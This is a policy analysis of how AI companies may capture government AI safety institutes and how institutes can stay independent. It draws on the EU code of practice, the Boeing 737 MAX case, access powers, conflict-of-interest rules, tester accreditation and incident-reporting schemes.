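| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer attention towards certain problems, measures or default rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Make their case at private meetings, dinners and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund researchers whose work reaches officials |
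| Information management | 9 | Withhold information, or release only what helps them |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence coverage through sponsorship, events and contacts |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more than they can assess |

These counts of opinions show that informed people noticed companies trying to set the agenda, but not how often the companies succeeded. The table may also have prompted some answers, and the sample was not random. Perhaps the most important finding is that most of the experts did not think companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many were uneasy about how much influence industry had. People who work for developers might have been even less inclined to see capture, so their absence from the sample makes this finding more credible.

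The interviews concerned AI policy as a whole and do not directly show what happens inside CAISI or AISI. The researchers also warn that influence may work differently once rules and institutions mature.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), and call for governments to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none.

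The numbers depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had collected in a private discussion forum, but in only 3% of the 75 found through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, their choices partly overlapped for 44, and they chose entirely different mechanisms for 35. They then settled the differences by discussion, which corrects careless mistakes, but the need for it also shows how much judgement the categories require.

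Many of the instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. The most common category outside public argument was evasion of the law, but a company that breaks privacy law has not necessarily changed a regulator's decisions. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list is a useful guide to what to look for, and the count of 249 shows how often the press reports such behaviour.

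### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better place to look for capture, because its drafts are public. The code gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which ran from autumn 2024 to July 2025. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part.

The European Commission invited AI developers to separate workshops with the chairs drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that these were the companies the code was mainly meant for. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access, while civil society groups had to rely largely on crowded meetings and written comments.

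Campaigners had also counted the Commission's own meetings. According to one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, 77% of senior officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. Those meetings took place before work on drafting the code began, and a count of meetings doesn't show what anyone said. Companies may also have asked for more meetings than charities did. But with a gap that wide, officials probably heard the companies' objections more often, and in more detail, than anyone else's.

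The Commission's reason for the workshops is fair. A developer can tell the chairs that a proposed test would take nine months or duplicate an existing one, and a charity probably can't. But that does not explain why the charity shouldn't attend and ask whether the test would really take nine months.

Birhane and colleagues say that the code grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. If so, the companies could be expected to want that result, but the chairs could also have reached it by deciding that the AI Act did not allow them to demand more, or that nobody could yet test for such risks reliably. Companies' reactions to the final text don't settle which explanation is right. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused, complaining that it went beyond the Act. Meta's refusal shows that the industry did not get everything it wanted, but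 the code could still be weaker than the public needed.

A researcher could test this properly by listing every important change between drafts, finding out who asked for it and who opposed it in writing, and checking whether it followed a workshop with developers. The campaigners would have a strong case if most of the changes that weakened the text came straight after those workshops and the chairs gave no reasons for them. The Commission would have a strong case if the chairs explained the changes and also rejected many of the companies' requests.

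### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft, and the FAA has never had enough engineers to do all the checking itself.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. A false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

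Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know the full extent of the change. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff and that the manuals left out MCAS as a result. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

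Deception alone is not capture, because an independent regulator can still believe a lie. But a congressional investigation found in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. A public body that repeatedly sets aside its own judgement because a company asks it to roughly meets Carpenter and Moss's criteria for capture.

The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft, which is far more power than CAISI or AISI has over a model, so legal powers are not a complete defence against capture. Rost observes that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees. Delegation can slowly erode that ability. Each task delegated to the company saves public money but gives public engineers less practice, until few of them could do the work themselves or recognise when the company has done it badly.

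AISI and CAISI are in a better position in one respect, because they run many of their own tests. The closer parallels are the companies that run their own tests in the MHRA's AI Airlock and the developers that see their Scale AI scores before deciding whether to share them.

The late change to MCAS is the part of the story that should worry institutes most. A developer can submit a model for testing in May, give it new tools in June and release it in July. The institute's result then applies to a version that nobody uses, and unless the developer mentions the change, the institute may not find out until something goes wrong.

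### Explanations other than capture

When an institute adopts a company's proposal, the company may simply have been right. Suppose that an institute receives 100 requests from companies and 100 from civil society groups. It accepts 90% of requests that come with test data and 20% of those that don't, regardless of who sent them. If 60 of the companies' requests include data but only 20 of the other groups' do, the institute accepts

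- 54 + 8 = 62 of the companies' requests
- 18 + 16 = 34 of the civil society groups' requests

The companies succeed nearly twice as often, although the officials have treated everyone alike. A critic looking for favouritism would have to compare requests with equally good evidence. It would be hard to defend accepting 50% of companies' unsupported requests but only 20% of charities' unsupported requests.

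But even equal treatment may not be enough. The companies have more data partly because they own the systems and decide who may test them. An institute that weighs the evidence it receives fairly can still reach conclusions that suit whoever controls that evidence, so information capture is hard to distinguish from honest persuasion. It would help to know whether the institute asked for the companies' raw data, repeated any of their tests, or looked for opposing evidence.

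Elected politicians may also have set the direction. The NIST consortium's new scope followed the White House's AI Action Plan, and a public body that carries out a president's policy is doing its job, even if its partners welcome that policy. Some people think the capture just happened higher up, in the White House. Birhane and colleagues quote a coalition of labour, consumer and other groups which says that "Big Tech interests" wrote the plan. If the coalition is right, making NIST more independent of its consortium members would not solve the problem.

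CAISI's decision to stop publishing research has several possible explanations. Officials may fear losing access to companies' models, the White House may want the results kept secret, or the center may have too little money and too many changes of director to finish its reports. Fear of losing access should have less effect on what CAISI publishes about open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them without permission. An institute that criticised those models freely but said nothing about its partners' models would look dependent on its partners. CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, but it has instructions to assess foreign competitors, so politics would explain that equally well. An American open-weight model would be a better test. If CAISI published that model's faults but not similar faults in a partner's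 closed model, fear of losing access would be the more likely explanation.

Identifying capture also requires some agreement about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals, including preventing harm, innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness. If an institute approves a weaker test so that hospitals can adopt AI sooner, whether it has served the public depends on which of these goals is used to judge it. An article in ProMarket adds that there is no accepted measure of capture and that few qualified people could apply one without bias. In AI, many of the people with the technical knowledge to judge whether a company has captured an institute have worked for one or the other.

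## Safeguards that keep an institute independent

Capture is hard to prove, so an institute needs to protect itself without waiting for proof. A practical way to judge a safeguard is to ask what it would stop a company from doing. Companies gain influence when an institute depends on them for access, when they control what it knows, when its staff share their outlook, and when rivals and critics can't afford to take part. No single rule deals with all of these, and every rule sacrifices some speed or candour.

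### A legal right of access

An institute that can demand access to a model has less reason to keep quiet about the model's faults. The European Union's AI Office has had this power since August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Act allows the office to evaluate general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. It may do so to check whether a developer is obeying the law when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a risk large enough to matter across the EU. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

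The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can set a minimum connection speed so that the company can't provide access that is too slow for testing. They can also order the company to stop logging the tests, because its engineers could otherwise read the questions and train the next version to pass.

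These powers go well beyond those of CAISI or AISI, but there is little experience of them so far. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Using the power takes time. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives, and the Commission must give the company a legal basis, reasons and a deadline. The company may challenge the decision in court, and its engineers will probably answer questions with a lawyer present. Article 92 therefore lets the office start with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards. A company may be more forthcoming if it knows a formal demand could follow.

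A European demand also can't override an order from the US government. If the White House told a developer to withhold a model, as it did with AISI in September, the developer would have to decide which government to disobey.

The power covers models, so it wouldn't let officials inspect a bank's payment agent. A similar power over deployers would have to cover their suppliers too. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its algorithm. When the state auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to provide complete and credible records in time. They propose requiring developers to share information with whoever evaluates a system built on their products.

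### Publication, and who may delay it

A right to test a model achieves little if the company can delay the report. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like privileges. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already tensions over publishing the findings.

An institute can settle most of these arguments before it tests anything. It could commit to publishing the method, the version tested, the number of attempts and the result. The company would have two weeks to correct factual errors and point out trade secrets, but could not edit the conclusions. If attackers could still exploit a flaw, a named official outside the testing team could withhold the findings about it for up to 90 days. The institute would announce the delay at once, without describing the flaw. It would also publish the names of its partners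 and contractors, and a record of who attended its meetings.

A rule that requires evaluators to publish their results makes it harder for a company to control what others know. It also gives officials some protection from pressure, because they can't be blamed for publishing a result they had no power to withhold.

Kalkar and colleagues also propose that evaluators write down their questions and methods in advance and label anything they try later as exploratory. If a company withheld information, the report would list the questions that evaluators couldn't answer as a result. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company couldn't pass an evaluation by withholding unfavorable files.

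Medical trials provide some evidence for fixing the plan first. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large heart and lung trials funded by a US government institute before and after 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome in advance. A significant benefit was found in 17 of 30 trials before 2000 and in 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it is a likely cause because researchers who can choose their outcome after seeing the data tend to find one that looks good.

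If an institute publishes its tests, developers can train on them. The institute can instead keep the tasks secret while they are in use, publish their type and scoring, and release them when it retires them. Publishing findings also makes some companies more careful about what they show an institute. A hospital might accept a public count of errors across thirty unnamed hospitals but not a page about its own errors, and the institute would often learn more by agreeing to the combined count.

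### Balanced membership and paid participation

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires an agency that sets up an outside advisory group to make the group's membership "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents. The agency has to announce meetings in advance, open most of them to the public and keep minutes, and a federal official has to attend. If a bank and a software company both want a weaker test, a hospital or a patients' group should also be on the committee, and a journalist can find out who argued for what.

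The law has large gaps. It covers groups that an agency "established or utilized" for advice, but in 1989 the Supreme Court read "utilized" narrowly. The court held that the law did not apply to an American Bar Association committee that the Justice Department had consulted for decades about possible judges. The law also generally doesn't cover groups whose members give individual views, as at a listening session. Many subcommittee meetings, where much of the drafting can happen, are also exempt if the subcommittee reports to a parent committee and not directly to the agency.

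Balanced membership is also hard to enforce. In another case from 1989, a consumer organisation complained that a federal committee on bacteria in food had no consumer advocates. The appeals court rejected the challenge, and one judge thought courts had no workable standard for deciding what "fairly balanced" meant.

NIST could voluntarily adopt the act's main rules for its AI consortium, starting with publishing the minutes of its meetings. It could also replace the word "fairly" with a numerical limit. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits the country's standards bodies, has a benchmark that no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. A similar cap on NIST's task groups would prevent developers and software vendors from outvoting everyone else, although someone would still have to decide whether a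 company such as Microsoft counts as a developer or a deployer.

A hospital gains little from a seat if it can't spare staff to fill it. Suppose an institute paid 20 small firms and civil society groups $1,000 a day to take part for half a day a week, 48 weeks a year. Each would receive $24,000 a year, and the total of $480,000 would be about 5% of CAISI's budget. NIST can't pay partners under a CRADA, so it would need to use a grant or a contract. The EU already funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment in European standard-setting. These organisations can argue their case, but only the national members vote in the two largest standards bodies.

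Paid critics may go easy on the institute that pays them. Funding them for fixed terms of two or three years, which the institute cannot cut short, would reduce that risk. The open meetings are a bigger problem for candour, since a bank won't describe a failed payment system in front of its competitors. The act lets agencies close a meeting to protect trade secrets, but if they do this every time a company has something informative to say, the public will learn little from the open sessions.

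### Conflict-of-interest rules

Financial conflicts of interest are the easiest to write rules about. US law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, and ethics rules generally require them to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year unless their agency authorises them to take part. An institute whose main job is to test five developers should publish how it will apply these rules before it recruits a director from one of them. Collin Burns could then have known how the rules would affect his role before he gave up his shares.

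Contractors need a different rule because the contracting firm itself can have a conflict of interest. The European Commission has written one for the outside experts who evaluate models on its behalf. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and the developer can object to an appointment. The Commission can end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.

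The rule requires officials to consider these contracts but doesn't ban them. A ban would exclude experienced firms such as Irregular. The Commission could hire Irregular to design a test and have someone else run it.

A stricter rule makes sense for firms that would profit from fixing the problems they find. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work at the company, which collapsed the following year. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want the same separation for AI, so a firm that evaluated a bank's chatbot could not also sell the bank advice on fixing it. The bank would have to explain its system to two firms and pay both.

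None of these safeguards addresses an outlook that evaluators share with developers. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and Kalkar and colleagues cite work on how far it overlaps, socially and professionally, with developers' staff. Forensic laboratories face a related problem, and some put mock cases into examiners' ordinary work to see how well they do when they don't know they are being tested. An AI institute could similarly have two people mark the same answers, telling only one of them which company's model produced them. The other may sometimes recognise the model by its style. Even so, if marks are consistently higher when a particular developer's name is visible, the institute has evidence of favouritism that a declaration of shareholdings would not reveal.

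### Accrediting testers in Singapore

An institute that can't test every application itself can still tell buyers which firms are able to test them. The AI Verify Foundation announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and launched it on 14 October. The first five firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

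AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to the regulator IMDA, accredits the testing firms. It checks whether a firm can deliver the testing services it claims to offer, using guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation doesn't guarantee the safety of any system a firm has tested. The programme doesn't cover differences between deployments or risks from connecting an application to other companies' systems, which are among the problems deployers know most about.

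The published criteria don't include independence from clients. A firm could meet all of them while earning 80% of its income from one developer. The foundation may ask about this privately, but a hospital choosing a tester from the list can't assume it does.

The firms also helped shape the practice that the foundation now measures them against. AIDX, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan were testers in the 2025 pilot, which IMDA used to write the Starter Kit, and Knovel took part in the later Sandbox. The Straits Times reported in May 2026 that all five had expressed early interest in accreditation (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*). The AI Verify Foundation thanked industry partners for their feedback on the scheme at its launch, and it offers accredited firms the chance to contribute to future standards.

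An innocent explanation is that very few companies had tested live AI applications in Singapore, so the foundation had to learn from those that had, and they would then be expected to pass. But a standard based on existing firms' practices can shut out a newcomer with a better method, the kind of protection from competitors that Stigler thought industries wanted. The effect could spread abroad, because in April Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, covering benchmarks and red teaming, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

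A practical exam would avoid most of the circularity. The foundation could build an application with hidden faults, give it to every candidate firm and count how many faults each one found, whatever method it used. Ten faults would be too few, because a firm that catches 70% of faults has about a 15% chance of finding at least nine of the ten. Fifty would separate good firms from mediocre ones much better. The foundation would have to build a new application each year, because firms that had already taken the exam would remember the old one.

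### Independent verification organisations

Under accreditation, the client can still choose its tester and keep the report private. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more ambitious plan based on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They argue that the leading developers now largely decide what evaluators assess, who does it, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results.

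Choice of tester alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose each testing firm has a 70% chance of finding a serious fault. If an outside body assigns one firm, the fault escapes 30% of the time. If the company can hire three firms and show customers only the best report, the chance that at least one report misses the fault is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

so the company will have a clean report to show about two times in three, even if all three firms are honest. Banks did something like this before the 2008 financial crisis, when they could take a security to another rating agency if the first refused to give it the top grade.

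Under the proposal, companies would have to pay into a common fund. An administrator that neither companies nor IVOs help govern would choose the evaluator, mainly on competence, and pay it for completed stages of work whatever the result. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick the replacement. A separate body would license the IVOs and check samples of their work, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about access. Each finding would apply to one version of a system in one setting. The same model might need an IVO's approval to screen job applicants but not to draft emails.

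The pooled fund has respectable precedents. American companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their trials. But Congress renews the drug fees every five years, after the regulator has negotiated its performance targets with the industry, so the companies that pay still have some say in those targets. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers, is more encouraging. Its funders do not choose or review its studies. In 2000 its reanalysis of two studies linking particles in the air to early deaths largely confirmed their findings, which industry had disputed.

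If the fund pays evaluators for each unsafe system they catch, it can discourage good testing, as Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) showed with a mathematical model in *Both Eyes Open*. In the model, an evaluator chooses whether to invest in good methods, and developers see that choice before deciding whether to be careful. If the evaluator invests, developers are careful, so the evaluator finds no unsafe systems and earns no bounty. Because good testing loses money, evaluators stop doing it and developers become careless again.

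The alternative is to pay the tester every time, unless the government later discovers a danger the tester should have caught. In the model, good testing costs the tester 1 unit more than it brings in from clients, and poor testing costs nothing. A bounty pays nothing when everyone behaves, which leaves the good tester at −1. A regular payment of 1.5 leaves it at +0.5, while a poor tester whose failures always come to light gets 0. This result is theoretical and uses simplified firms, but it supports the proposal to pay for completed work rather than for faults found.

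Lawmakers have acted faster than the institutions they need have developed. California passed a law in September 2026 for designating IVOs but did not require any company to use one. Connecticut has a pilot with up to five IVOs. Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028, limited to catastrophic risks. A draft federal bill would have CAISI license IVOs for the most advanced models. To follow Kalkar and colleagues' rule that the licensing body should not run evaluations, CAISI would have to give up testing. Otherwise, it would be licensing its competitors.

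Several of the bodies in the plan don't exist, and a company could wait months for a licensed evaluator, an approved plan and perhaps an arbitrator. The people who wrote the plan work for organisations involved in evaluating AI, so they may gain if it goes ahead. Their complaint about the current laws is still fair, because most of these laws concentrate on developers and catastrophes and offer little help to a bank that wants to know whether its own assistant works.

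### Protected reporting in aviation

Paying testers for vigilance works only if someone finds out what they missed, and the people who use the system every day are most likely to know. Aviation has a way of getting such people to report what they know.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

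The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party. The FAA still pays for the scheme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may phone the person who filed a report for details. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the identification slip to that person and add many of the anonymous accounts to a public database. If a danger looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

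To encourage reporting, the FAA also waives the fine or licence suspension for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has no other recent violation on her record. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people trust it. Its effect on safety is much harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved since 1976.

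For an AI institute, this would keep companies from controlling the information it receives, since a nurse or a bank clerk could report a fault without asking the legal department. CAISI and AISI could take NASA's role because they don't regulate anyone, but that also means they have no penalties to waive. A hospital regulator or a bank supervisor would have to offer that protection. Waiving penalties helps pilots because they fear losing their licences, but a clerk is more likely to fear losing her job, and only employment law or real anonymity can help with that.

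NASA warns users of its database that they cannot tell from the reports how common a problem is. People choose whether to report, so the counts have the same weakness as the responses in the earlier example, where successful companies answered an institute's call and failing ones did not.

### Compulsory reporting in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help control a power grid, to report serious incidents to a national authority. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Providers have between two and fifteen days to report, depending on the incident (Jones Walker, 2025). The authority then has seven days to take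 appropriate measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. Deployers must also tell the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the article's own starting date, but the duty to report applies only to high-risk systems, and amendments that summer postponed the rules for those systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The duty will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

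Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) does not cover that duty.

Even when the rules apply in full, reports about deployed AI will be spread across different authorities. Where another EU law already requires equivalent reports, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a bank's AI system fails, the bank's financial supervisor might therefore be the only authority with a record of it. An institute would need an agreement with each authority to see all the reports, and AISI and CAISI, which are outside the EU, have no automatic right to see any of them.

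### What each kind of report would reveal

In a hypothetical example, a hospital system makes 10,000 recommendations a year, 100 of them wrong. Staff catch 90 of the errors, but the other ten reach patients, and one does serious harm. The table adds a third source of information, a check of 500 recommendations chosen at random.

| Source | What the institute receives | What it could learn | What it would miss |
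|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | 1 case, if the hospital realises that the AI was involved | That the system can seriously harm a patient | The 99 errors that did no serious harm |
| Protected reports | 20 cases, if staff report a fifth of all errors | How errors arise and how staff catch them | The true error rate, and errors nobody noticed |
| Random check | About 5 errors | An error rate of about 1%, plausibly between 0.3% and 2.3% | Most rare faults, including the one that did serious harm |

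The protected reports would be the most useful for designing a new test, because in them witnesses describe near misses in their own words. An institute can also use them to judge how close a system came to doing harm. If 18 of the 20 reports describe a tired nurse catching a wrong dose at the last moment, removing the human check would be a very bad idea.

Under compulsory reporting, a company can't lawfully conceal its worst failure. But its reports may be less candid, since a regulator could use them to fine the company or a patient could use them to sue. A random check can measure the failure rate, which neither compulsory nor protected reports can do, but somebody has to pay experts to review 500 cases at each hospital. An institute with little money could begin with protected reports and save random checks for systems that keep appearing in them.

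### Whether separation leaves an institute ignorant

All these rules put some distance between an institute and the companies it learns from. One could object that this makes it harder for the institute's staff to learn how AI behaves at work, which they already know too little about. A contractor with no developer clients may never have seen a frontier model before release. An engineer who knows that every meeting will appear in a public register won't tell the institute informally that a popular benchmark is worthless. The quick repair of ChatGPT Agent after CAISI's tests came from a voluntary relationship, and formal demands might have taken longer and found less.

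This objection is partly right, because people share some knowledge only with those they trust, and a strict enough rule will stop them from sharing it. For example, the Commission has to consider 12 months of a testing firm's contracts, and the firm learned the most during those months.

An institute can listen to a company without letting it decide anything. In the IVO plan, companies may give technical advice on what a contract should require, but they have no vote on who wins it. At the Health Effects Institute, vehicle makers help pay for the research but do not judge it. It is most important to separate the people who gather information from the people who decide what to publish, and even an institute with 30 staff can do this. For example, two evaluators could spend months inside a developer, and a colleague who has never worked with the company could decide whether to publish their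 report.

An institute can be close to AI companies without knowing how people use AI at work. It can know every safety researcher at Anthropic, for example, and not know what a ward manager does when the AI contradicts a doctor. It would learn more from anonymous reports by nurses or from placing staff in a hospital, and neither would make it dependent on a developer.

Companies will still hold a few things back from an institute that publishes by default. This will affect a small institute more than the AI Office, which can demand the information they withhold. An institute without legal powers might reasonably keep some conversations off the record while it is learning how a system works, but it has much less justification for withholding a result that a hospital or a bank could use.
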